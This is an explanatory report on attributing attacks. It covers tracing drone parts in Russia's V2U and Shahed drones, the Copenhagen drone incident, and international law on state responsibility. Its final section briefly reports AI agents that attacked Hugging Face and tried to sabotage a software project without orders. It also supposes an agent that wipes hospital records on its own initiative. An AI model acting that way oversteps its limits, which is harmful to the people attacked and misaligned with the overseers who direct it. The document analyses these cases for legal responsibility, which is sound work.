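| Speed controller | T-MOTOR | China |
| Light sensor | Sony | Japan |
| Relay | TE Connectivity | Ireland |
| Modem and router | Microdrive, using Chinese components | Russia |

From this list alone, the V2U would look like a Chinese drone. The SIM card in its modem even came from a Ukrainian mobile operator.

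The case for Russia as the operator depends on where and how the drone appeared. HUR first spotted it in September 2024 at an event in Kazan, where photographs show cadets from a Russian tank school with what seem to be V2Us. Its first known combat use was in February 2025 in Ukraine's Sumy region, which borders Russia. By mid-May, Russia was using 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected recovered drones. HUR and Beskrestnov both support Ukraine in the war, but few parties other than the Russian armed forces could plausibly launch that many drones at Ukraine.

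The developer is harder to identify. Fakty's *Розвідник з ШІ* (2025) reports that in August, Beskrestnov still considered the developer and manufacturer unknown and said the drone had no Russian parts. HUR did find the Microdrive modem, but its components are Chinese, so he and HUR may only disagree about what counts as a Russian part. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone* reports that HUR also named a Russian company, Khimevraziya, as a key supplier. Khimevraziya presumably knows who its customer was but is unlikely to tell Ukraine.

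The Nvidia module hardly narrows the search, because many companies use Jetson computers, including the Western drone makers Helsing and Skydio, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* reports that Russia's Lancet-3 drone also has one. OECD's *Nvidia AI Microcomputer Found in New Russian Missile* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile.

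Software can be a better lead than parts. Beskrestnov found names in the V2U's software for a strike drone, a reconnaissance drone and a courier drone. The reconnaissance version has since appeared at the front, which suggests that one developer is producing a planned range of drones, though the names do not identify that developer.

In the Lancet's case, a software name pointed to the drone's maker. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that an AI feature called "Ira" guides the drone in the last part of an attack. In a study for the think tank CSIS, Bondar (2026) found that ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, uses the name IRRA for software on its civilian drones, and suggested that the military and civilian software share a design. The resemblance is persuasive partly because investigators already knew that ZALA Aero made the Lancet. With only the name, they would have had to rule out other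 companies with similar product names.

### Following a part to its buyer

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) documents weapons in war zones and traces their past owners. Its investigators photograph a weapon, record its serial number and other marks, and ask the manufacturer who bought it. They then ask each buyer the same question until they find where the weapon left authorised custody.

UN investigators do much the same. In 2003, a UN panel found Serbian Zastava M70 rifles throughout Liberia, recorded some of their serial numbers and sent them to Serbia's defence ministry (Small Arms Survey, 2009). Both government troops and rebels had these rifles, so the make alone would not have shown which side had fired one.

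Many requests get no answer. Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* counts 3,087 requests between 2015 and 2019 and 1,238 formal responses, a rate of 40%. Suppose a part has passed through three companies and each has a 40% chance of replying. If the replies are independent, the chance of hearing from all three is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or about 6%

Seven European states answered more than 95% of CAR's requests. At that rate the chance would be about 86%. A smuggler therefore has a good reason to route parts through places that rarely answer requests.

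Missing records are another obstacle. In 30% of CAR's attempted traces, the records had been discarded or had reportedly expired, or the company or state that held them no longer existed. International guidelines ask states to keep most firearms records for at least 20 years, but 71% of the weapons that CAR could date were older than that. Drone parts are usually much newer, so age is less of a problem. They are more likely to be hard to trace because ordinary electronics pass through many resellers and often fall outside arms-control rules.

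Islamic State modified shop-bought drones to drop explosives. In 2017, CAR traced some of these drones to several countries in Europe and the Middle East. The manufacturer did not share precise sales records, but it had already electronically blocked its drones from flying in Iraq and Syria.

Ukraine has started sending serial numbers to the governments of the countries where the parts were made. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the president's sanctions commissioner, said in July 2026 that it had supplied hundreds (President of Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers*, 2026). A serial number is more useful than a part's model name because it may be traced to one sale instead of thousands. Vlasiuk says this work is why a Dutch company's parts no longer appear in Shahed drones, but parts made in 2025 were still reaching Russia from the United States, Germany, Japan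 and elsewhere.

Sellers can also falsify the paperwork. Nordsint's *Geraniums in bloom* (2026) describes how journalists posing as a Russian military contractor spoke to Harxon, a Chinese maker of satellite navigation antennas. Harxon's representatives admitted working with Alabuga, the Russian factory that builds Shahed-type drones. The antennas were declared as agricultural components when they left China, so customs records alone would have suggested that the buyers were farmers.

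### When someone has removed the markings

Stamping a serial number into steel compresses the metal underneath. Filing the surface flat removes the visible number but often leaves some of the compressed metal behind, according to RTI International's *Performance Evaluation and Utility Assessment of Magneto-Optical Sensor Technology*. Acid etches this metal at a different rate from the metal around it, so the digits may reappear when an examiner polishes the surface and applies acid. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime lists magnetic particles, electrolysis and heat as other common methods of recovering the number.

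An investigator may be able to trace a weapon from only part of its serial number. If two digits of a seven-digit number are unreadable, the weapon could be any of 100. If they are the last two digits, the 100 candidates have consecutive numbers, and the factory may well have sent them all to the same customer. If they are the first two, the candidates are 100,000 numbers apart and probably went to many customers, so the investigator needs another clue, such as the year of manufacture.

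Henwood (2023), in *Obliterated Firearms Markings Documented in an African Country*, studied 126 guns from which local people had deliberately removed the serial numbers and factory marks. CAR had documented them over ten years in a country Henwood calls "Country X". The guns' construction still showed that most were AK-pattern rifles, but many countries have made such rifles. Henwood also examined the damage to each gun to work out what type of tool had caused it.

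Matching damage could suggest that two guns passed through the same workshop, but this is weak evidence if the damage was done with an ordinary file or grinder. It would also point to whoever disguised the guns, who may not have made or fired them.

CAR's iTrace database is another way to identify a weapon with missing marks. According to WCO News, it finds similar weapons by comparing their technical features, batch numbers, serial numbers and histories, even if the original sales records no longer exist. In one trace shown by The Firearm Blog (2014), investigators followed a Type 56 rifle with a partly erased serial number from China to Sudan.

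Acid is less useful for restoring markings on drone electronics, because a chip's markings are usually on its plastic case. An examiner can instead dissolve the case and look for the maker's marks on the silicon. If the part still works, its memory may also contain an identifier that nobody erased.

### The Shahed and its Russian copy

On 13 September 2022, Ukrainian forces recovered a drone near Kupiansk with the Russian name "Geran-2" on its body. It was an Iranian Shahed-136, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. The name correctly suggested a Russian operator, but anyone who took it as evidence of who developed the drone would have identified the wrong country.

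By July 2023, a drone marked Geran-2 could have come from a Russian factory. Conflict Armament Research (2023) compared the design and main components of two wrecked Geran-2s with those of earlier wrecks and concluded that Russia had begun to build its own version. Defense Mirror's *Russia Localizes Production of Iranian Shahed Kamikaze Drones Report* and Long War Journal's *More Evidence That Russia’s Making Iranian Drones* describe the main differences between the two versions.

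| Feature | Iranian-built drone | Russian-built drone |
|---|---|---|
| Fibreglass body | Has an extra internal structure | Lacks that structure |
| Satellite navigation antennas | From Tallysman, a Canadian company | Part of a Russian Kometa unit |
| Warhead | Supplied by Iran | Has Cyrillic markings and appears Russian |

The origin of the individual components would have been poor evidence of who built the drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has likely started producing its domestic version of Shahed drones* (2023) reports that the two Russian-built drones contained parts from at least 22 companies in seven countries, including the United States and Switzerland. The Kometa is much better evidence than a Swiss chip, because Russia uses the Kometa in other weapons and an Iranian factory would have had little reason to fit it. Together with the changed body and warhead, it is strong evidence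 of a Russian manufacturer.

Drones from Alabuga's early batches would have been harder to classify, because they could have come out of a Russian factory with almost entirely Iranian parts. *Alabuga's Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024), from the Institute for Science and International Security, cites internal Alabuga documents that describe a $1.75 billion contract with Iran for 6,000 drones. Iran supplied about 600 disassembled drones and components for almost 1,350 more, after which Alabuga had to find its own components for over 4,000.

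A Shahed drone's design shows that Iran developed it, but doesn't show who used it. According to the Open Source Munitions Portal, Iranian forces and Iran-backed groups were using Shaheds in the Middle East before Russia adopted them. An investigator who finds one in the Middle East has to establish who launched it and, if it was an Iran-backed group, whether Iran directed the attack.

### From the wreck to the launcher

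A drone's range limits where it could have taken off. A V2U flying at 60 km/h for one hour can travel 60 km, so it must have taken off within 60 km of the wreck, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. Beskrestnov estimates a range of up to 80 km, which increases the area to 20,100 square kilometres. Near a front line, this area will include land held by both armies. Radar tracks or sightings along the route can show which direction the drone came from.

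Radio links can narrow the area much further. When a pilot controls a drone by radio, receivers in two places can each measure the direction of the signal, and the lines cross near the transmitter. The early V2Us instead used a Ukrainian mobile network, whose owner may have had records of when and where each SIM card connected. The card's buyer could be another lead, though the records might contain only a false name or the name of an innocent reseller.

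Autonomy can remove this evidence. According to Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026), Beskrestnov reported in September 2025 that he had now examined three V2U drones without a modem. Because they had no communication link, Ukraine had nothing to jam and no signal to trace to a pilot.

The change was not permanent on every V2U. In February 2026, Beskrestnov reported one with a Chinese mesh modem, a radio that can relay data through other drones. UNIAN's *Китайський МЕШ-модем "засвітився" на ще одному дроні окупантів* reports that the same manufacturer's modems had already turned up on Shahed-type drones and three other types that Russia uses. This suggests the V2U's manufacturer shares a supplier with other Russian drone programmes, but it does not show that one company makes them all. Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* describes Geran-2 wrecks with mesh modems and thermal cameras, which let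 an operator control the drone during flight.

Finding an AI module in a drone does not prove that the AI carried out the attack. ZALA Aero said a Lancet had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the final approach looked more like the work of a human pilot. If so, a person would have been controlling the Lancet over a radio link.

A drone that flies without a pilot has to carry information a pilot could otherwise provide, and some of it may survive a crash. The terrain photographs on a V2U's drive must cover enough of its route for it to navigate, so they could help show where it took off. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes pre-loaded images of tanks, artillery and air defences that the drone compares with the view from its camera. If the images show equipment that only Ukraine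 uses, they are good evidence that the operator was fighting Ukraine.

Examiners may also recover the drone's AI model and compare its weights with those from another drone, much as investigators compared Pangu with Qwen. A match would be useful mainly if nobody had published the model. But the explosion may destroy the drive, and a careful developer could encrypt it.

When a drone selects its own target, the choice is weaker evidence of what the operator intended. In May 2025, Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived towards vehicles and people near a market. If pilots had been steering, this would have been strong evidence that somebody meant to attack the market. Long War Journal suggests that the AI may have been unable to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones, or that its developers may have set it to attack both, since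 soldiers often travel in civilian vehicles. The target images in a recovered drone could help decide between these explanations.

### Copenhagen: drones without wreckage

Copenhagen Airport suspended flights on 22 September 2025 after people reported drones in its airspace. The next day, Danish police blamed "a capable operator" who wanted to show off, but said they had no suspects and did not know whether the drones were Russian, according to Dawn's *Copenhagen, Oslo airports reopen after drone sightings*. Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen called the incident the most serious attack on Denmark's critical infrastructure to date, according to *Denmark PM* (Burke and Silk, 2025). She did not directly accuse anyone, and Russia denied involvement.

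One early theory was that the drones had come from a ship. EBU Spotlight's *Drone sightings close Copenhagen and Oslo airports* (2025) noted that several civilian ships had passed through the strait during the incident on their way to Russian Baltic ports. To weigh this evidence, investigators would need to know how many such ships pass on an ordinary night. If several usually do, their presence would be only weak evidence that one of them had launched a drone.

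The police had described the operator's abilities before they had established that there was a drone. Their investigation lasted nine months. They interviewed witnesses, watched video footage and went through data on air and ship traffic, according to B.T.'s *Københavns Politi præsenterer konklusioner af droneefterforskning* (2026). In June 2026 they announced that they could neither confirm nor rule out drones at the airport, had identified no suspects and were closing the case, as The Straits Times' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026) reported. The remaining evidence was witness statements and a few radar echoes that Søren Thomassen, who led the investigation, could not explain, according to Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* (2026).

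People in Denmark reported more than 7,000 incidents over several days, but police confirmed drones in none of them (Swissinfo, *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto*, 2026). The number of reports does not make drones almost certain, because the reports were not independent. News of the airport's closure gave people a reason to look up and to suspect any light they saw. The police also acknowledged that they lacked suitable detection equipment, so their failure to confirm a drone is fairly weak evidence that there were none.

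The armed forces were more confident about their own bases. Forsvarskommandoen's *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026), a summary from Denmark's military command, covers nearly 200 reports from its units between 22 September and 6 October. It cites soldiers' observations and technical information to conclude that several of the reports involved drones, but it also concludes that some of the others very probably did not. In one case, soldiers at the Borris training area fired 43 shots at an object that several witnesses estimated was 150 to 200 metres up. Air-traffic data showed no relevant flights there at the time, which makes a passenger plane unlikely but does not identify the object.

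At one air base, soldiers tried to stop suspected drones with jamming and a shotgun, and later found no wreckage. The military had no clear idea how many drones normally flew over its bases, so it could not accurately judge how unusual the situation was. Reports increased just as it posted extra soldiers to watch the sky. Until 29 September, its reports used the heading "drone incident" even when nobody had confirmed a drone, which could easily have made the evidence look stronger than it was.

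Neither investigation named an operator. Michael Hyldgaard, Denmark's chief of defence, said the military had no proof but "if you put it all together, I think it can be deduced", and described the incidents as part of a hybrid war against Denmark and the West. He was alluding to Russia, and based his inference on its other activities in Europe. Those activities make Russia a reasonable suspect, but they do not show who flew these drones.

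Because the operator was unknown, Denmark also could not say whether its sovereignty had been violated. Forsvarskommandoen notes that only states can violate another state's sovereignty, so Denmark first has to know whom a drone belongs to. Until then, an unauthorised drone is normally a matter for the police.

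## When evidence is enough to hold a state responsible

A victim can sometimes hold a state responsible for an attack without identifying the attacker. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held Albania responsible for an attack on British warships, although nobody had established who carried it out.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The British navy had already swept the route for mines and found it clear. The destroyer Saumarez struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the Volage struck another while towing her away. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found a newly laid minefield in the same place and cut 22 mines loose.

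Britain first claimed that Albania had laid the mines, but it offered no evidence, and Albania pointed out that it had no navy. Britain then claimed that two Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav naval officer, Karel Kovacic, testified that he had seen men loading mines onto two minesweepers at the port of Sibenik. The ships left around 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. The judges found that this did not prove what the ships had done off Albania, and said that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" required more certainty. They concluded that the minelayers remained unknown.

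Britain's third claim was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The court agreed, but not simply because Albania controlled its waters. A state's control of its territory does not prove that it knows about everything that happens there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But that control often prevents the victim from collecting direct evidence, so the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", as long as the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt".

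Some of that evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. Albania had been watching the strait closely, had fired towards two British cruisers in May, and had ordered its look-outs to report every movement. After the British found the minefield, Albania protested about the minesweepers but not about the mines, even though anyone who laid them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. It also opened no investigation.

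The rest of the evidence was physical. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent two to two and a half hours in the area. The experts then sent a blacked-out motor ship past an Albanian look-out post on a moonless night. Observers heard it at 1,800 metres and first saw it at 570 metres. The experts concluded that look-outs keeping a normal watch must have noticed the minelaying.

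Albania's look-outs reported the British ships almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody warned the ships. The court held that this failure made Albania responsible for the explosions and the deaths, and that Albania owed compensation. The court based the duty to warn partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts "contrary to the rights of other States".

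### When an act counts as the state's own

Failing to warn was Albania's own act, but to hold a state responsible for an attack, the victim has to link the attacker to the state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) explains how these rules apply to hacking. The four lawyers who wrote it, two from Chinese universities and two from European ones, agree that the attribution rules reflect customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

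Article 4 covers a state's organs, such as its army, its ministries and its intelligence services. It can also cover a group with no official status if the group depends completely on the state and has no real autonomy. Under Article 7, a state cannot escape responsibility by showing that an official broke the rules. If a military hacker uses official equipment to shut down another country's power grid without permission, the state is still responsible. It is not responsible under these articles if the same hacker breaks into a bank purely for private profit.

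Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but have legal power to use public authority. A private railway company with police powers acts for the state when its guards arrest someone, but not when it sells tickets. Similarly, a security company might act for the state when it carries out a government contract for national cyber defence, but not when it does ordinary work for a bank.

Article 8 covers private people and companies acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough to make the state responsible. Instructions are the simplest, because an official asks for something and the group does it. Direction suggests a continuing relationship in which the state leads without spelling out every step. Chen and colleagues list forms of support that are not enough, including encouragement, shelter, money and tools.

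Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for a private group's act afterwards by clearly acknowledging the act and adopting it as its own. Approving of the act or benefiting from it is not enough.

### Effective control and overall control

Courts have disagreed most about how much control Article 8 requires. The stricter test comes from the ICJ's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, who were rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped plan their operations. Nicaragua wanted the court to hold the United States responsible for the rebels' violations of the laws of war.

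The court refused to hold the United States responsible for the contras' violations, because the contras could have committed them without American control. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the violations occurred. The United States was still responsible for its own support of the contras, and for some acts by a separate group of Latin American agents, whom American officials had paid, instructed and supervised as they mined Nicaraguan ports.

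The main argument for this test is that a state should answer for what it does and not for everything its allies do. A government that gives a group money and weapons may have little say over whom the group attacks. The main objection is that a state can avoid responsibility by paying for a campaign and leaving the details to others.

In 1999 the ICTY, the UN tribunal for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars, rejected the strict test for organised groups. In an appeal in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, it had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on how closely Yugoslavia controlled the Bosnian Serb forces. The judges held that "overall control" was enough. The state must do more than provide money and equipment. It must also help plan and supervise the group's military operations, but it need not order each one.

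The first of the tribunal's two reasons was that members of an organised group follow its commanders, so a state that controls the group as a whole is using it much as it would use its own army. Individuals and loose crowds have no such chain of command, so for them the tribunal still required specific instructions from the state or its public approval afterwards.

The second was that earlier tribunals had not always required strict control. In the Stephens case, a claims commission held Mexico responsible for a killing by an irregular guard without asking whether anyone had ordered it. The tribunal also cited the Yeager case, in which Iran was held responsible for revolutionary guards who forced Americans from their home in 1979. Yeager is weaker support than it seems, because the guards were doing police work after the regular police had lost control, and the 2001 articles have a separate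 rule, Article 9, for people who step in when the authorities are absent.

The ICJ kept its own test in 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia. According to Antonio Cassese's *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*, the court accepted that overall control might help decide whether a war is international but found it "unpersuasive" for deciding whether a state is responsible. The court saw no logical need to use the same test for both questions. The ICTY had argued that both depend on whether the fighters were acting for the state.

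Most courts and scholars favour the effective control test. Chen and colleagues think the overall control test could one day become a special rule for hacking, where states often work through deniable groups, but that it is too early to say this has happened. They also doubt that overall control would solve the problem, because many hacking groups are too loosely organised to meet that test.

### An unmarked cluster and a hospital

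Suppose a private firm rents a computing cluster in an unmarked data centre in State A. The firm uses it to run an AI agent that breaks into hospital computer systems in State B and wipes their records. State B traces the attack to the building but cannot find out the firm's name or whether it works for State A's government. Assume that the attack would be unlawful if State A had carried it out, since attributing an act to a state does not by itself make the act unlawful.

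| Route | What State B has to show | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| State organ (Article 4) | Officials ran the agent, or the firm depended completely on the state | Staff records, logins from a military network |
| Public authority (Article 5) | The firm had a legal mandate to use government powers and was using them | The contract, records linking the attack to that work |
| Instructions (Article 8) | Officials asked the firm to carry out the attack | Messages, informants |
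| Effective control (Article 8) | Officials controlled this operation and could have stopped it | Records of officials approving targets or pausing the agent |
| Overall control (minority view) | The firm was an organised group whose operations officials helped to plan | Payments, together with minutes of planning meetings |
| Failure to prevent harm | State A knew about the attack and did not take reasonable steps to stop it | A dated warning and State A's response |

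Tracing the attack to the data centre does not meet any of these legal tests, even if a state-owned company owns the building, because international law normally treats such a company as separate from the state. If State A had given the firm free chips, it would be a sponsor in the ordinary sense, but that alone would not make it responsible for the attack. A label such as "state-sponsored", which Anthropic gave the group GTG-1002, therefore does not show which legal test, if any, the evidence meets.

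The overall control test would help State B only if a court accepted it and applied it to a company. The tribunal developed the test for armed groups. The tribunal's first reason applies fairly well to a company, since staff follow their managers' orders, but no settled rule extends the test to companies.

Finding the firm's name might not help either, because State B would still need evidence of the firm's dealings with the government, such as an order or a record of officials supervising the attack.

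### The duty to stop known harm

Under the last route in the table, State B could hold State A responsible without identifying the operator. As in the Corfu case, State B would have to show that State A knew about the harm and failed to act.

Proving that knowledge from circumstances would be harder than in 1949, because nobody can see from the street what a cluster is doing, whereas a look-out can see a ship 500 metres away. State A may have approved the building and supplied its electricity without knowing who rents the chips. If its intelligence service was monitoring the firm's traffic, that would be much stronger evidence that it knew.

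State B can avoid much of this difficulty by sending a warning. A group of government experts from countries including China, France, Germany and India wrote in a 2021 United Nations report that the affected state should notify the state from which the activity is coming. That state should acknowledge the notice and take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and end the activity. The experts do not expect a state to monitor everything on its networks, and one that lacks the skills to respond may ask others for help. Receiving a notice does not mean that the state is responsible for the attack or accepts the accusation.

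Suppose State B sends State A the building's address and the relevant network logs on Monday. If State A disconnects the cluster on Tuesday, it has probably done its duty, even if it never finds out who rented the cluster. If State A does nothing for three weeks while the agent attacks more hospitals, State B has a much better case, though mainly for the damage after the warning unless it can show that State A knew earlier. State A could not answer a demand for an explanation just by saying it didn't know, because the ICJ rejected that answer in the Corfu Channel case.

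It is less clear how far this duty binds states online. The UN experts presented their guidance as a voluntary norm, but the European members of Chen's group think a state is legally obliged to stop a wrongful operation that starts in or passes through its networks. The UN norm concerns "internationally wrongful acts", a term that normally means acts by states, although the experts say it also covers private groups. The ICJ's phrase, acts contrary to other states' rights, fits a private attacker more easily.

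Some writers would require the state where an attack began to prove its innocence, because that state has the best access to the evidence. Chen and colleagues find no such rule in current law. The UN experts also said that tracing an attack to a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

### How certain the victim has to be

International courts have no single standard of proof. Chen and colleagues describe four that they use:

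- **Prima facie evidence** is enough to support a claim unless the other side rebuts it.
- **Preponderance of evidence** means that the evidence for a claim outweighs the evidence against it.
- **Clear and convincing evidence** makes the claim highly probable.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt** leaves no room for rational doubt.

The ICJ has asked for more certainty when the accusation is graver. In the 2007 case, which concerned genocide, it required "fully conclusive" evidence.

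Courts do not normally turn these standards into percentages, but a rough calculation shows why a claim about failing to prevent harm can be easier to prove. Suppose State B is 95% sure that the attack came from the cluster. If it did, State B is 90% sure that the firm was running the agent, and if that is also true, 60% sure that State A ordered the attack. The chance that all three are true is

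0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.51, or 51%

This barely passes the second standard and falls far short of the fourth. To show that State A failed to act, State B does not need to identify the firm or find an order. If State B is 98% sure that State A received and understood the warning, the combined probability is 0.95 × 0.98, or 93%. State B would still have to show that State A could reasonably have stopped the attack.

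Most disputes never reach a court, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, as Britain and Albania had. State B would have to decide for itself whether to take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement with State A. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful but are allowed in order to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. A political accusation is not enough to justify them.

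According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view is that a state needs stronger evidence for a more severe response. The group's European members see no fixed legal standard outside court, but a state that retaliates against the wrong country may itself break the law. The Chinese members think the evidence must reach some minimum level, though they acknowledge that level is hard to define. Governments have also been vague. Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty, while Brazil argues that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard.

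### Whether states have to publish their evidence

The UN experts said that accusations against states "should be substantiated", and described publishing the supporting evidence as voluntary. Chen and colleagues found no government that had said international law requires states to publish evidence. Russia came closest, saying that nobody should publicly blame a state without supplying the necessary technical evidence. Germany holds that explaining an accusation can make the decision more legitimate, but it does not treat disclosure as a duty.

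There are good reasons to keep evidence secret. Publishing a message may expose an informant or reveal that an intelligence service can read a group's communications. Publishing evidence also shows attackers which mistakes to correct and gives forgers something to copy, such as the header they copied in Olympic Destroyer.

Publishing evidence can also reveal the accusing state's own wrongdoing. If State B learned who was running the agent by hacking into the data centre, it may have violated State A's sovereignty. The Chinese members of Chen's group argue that a state should not base a public accusation on illegally obtained evidence, and that retaliation based on it would be unlawful. The European members think the state can still use the evidence but must answer separately for obtaining it illegally. The Corfu case supports the Europeans to some extent. Britain had swept the minefield against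 Albania's wishes, and the court ruled that this violated Albania's sovereignty but still relied on what the minesweepers had found.

The case for disclosure is that other people can then find mistakes in the evidence. An accused state cannot show that a log is forged if it cannot see the log. The Chinese members add that undisclosed evidence makes false accusations more likely, and therefore also unjustified countermeasures or even military action in self-defence. A false accusation alone may break no law, so a careless accuser faces little legal penalty unless it also retaliates.

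A state can publish only some of its evidence. State B could release the network logs and the date of its warning, and show its more sensitive evidence confidentially to other governments or an independent panel. This approach is especially suitable for a claim that State A ignored a warning, because State A already has the most important document, the warning letter.

### Agents that act without orders

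The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without an order from anyone at OpenAI. If a military cyber command had been running them, its state would probably have been responsible even without an order. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) and *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) both argue that Article 4 already covers such cases, because an organ's conduct is the state's conduct, whoever or whatever carried out the individual action.

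Chen and colleagues are less sure. They warn that AI may obscure the human involvement that state responsibility has traditionally depended on. When a state's own organs run the agent, the two newer papers have the better argument. Officials decided to run it, and a state is already responsible for soldiers who disobey orders while on duty. It would be odd if the state were less responsible for software that acted against its instructions.

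This could apply to the AI Security Institute's agent, which tried to sabotage an outside software project without being told to. Britain would struggle to deny that the conduct was its own, because the institute is a government body. That would not settle whether the conduct broke international law.

Holding an individual responsible is harder. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a commander may authorise a system long before it attacks, and that the system may work too fast to give any warning of the harm. The record of who authorised the system would be valuable evidence, but international law does not require the state to show it to its own parliament or public.

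Responsibility is harder to establish when a state hires a private firm. Suppose State A hires a firm to look for security flaws in State B's hospitals without damaging anything, and the firm's AI agent wipes the records on its own initiative. Chen and colleagues read Article 8 to mean that State A is not responsible for acts beyond its instructions. The ICTY took a broader view of people whom a state hires for a lawful task. It said that a state would be responsible if, for example, a private detective it hired to protect a diplomat mistreated him. State B could make the same argument if the search for flaws was lawful.

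If officials had effective control of the operation, State A would be responsible even if the agent ignored a particular instruction. This gives governments an incentive to let the firm do as it likes, because officials who watch the agent and keep a way to shut it down create evidence of control. The duty to prevent harm reduces this incentive only if officials find out what the agent is doing.

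Responsibility may also depend on what officials could have foreseen. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes AI tools that predict how an attack on one system will affect others, such as electricity and water supplies. If State A had run such a tool and it had predicted that the hospitals would fail, State A could hardly claim that it did not foresee the damage.

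Lawyers disagree about whether any of this requires new rules. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports on a workshop that dealt mainly with the law of war. Some participants thought AI changed the scale of hacking but not its nature, so existing law was enough. Others thought attacks might soon become too frequent for states to handle, and wanted to keep the question open.

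The use of many agents by each person could make the existing tests harder to apply. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a case in which 17,000 people controlled an average of nearly 90 agents each, and warns that responsibility becomes much harder to trace when a few people act through so many machines. The effective control test requires evidence about a particular operation, and a person running 90 agents may not know what each one is doing.

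Just Security adds that separate agents could carry out a single campaign while appearing unconnected. If 200 agents each disrupted one clinic for an hour, State B might record 200 minor crimes and never consider whether a state was behind them. If State B noticed that all 200 agents ran on the same cluster, it could send State A one warning about the whole campaign.
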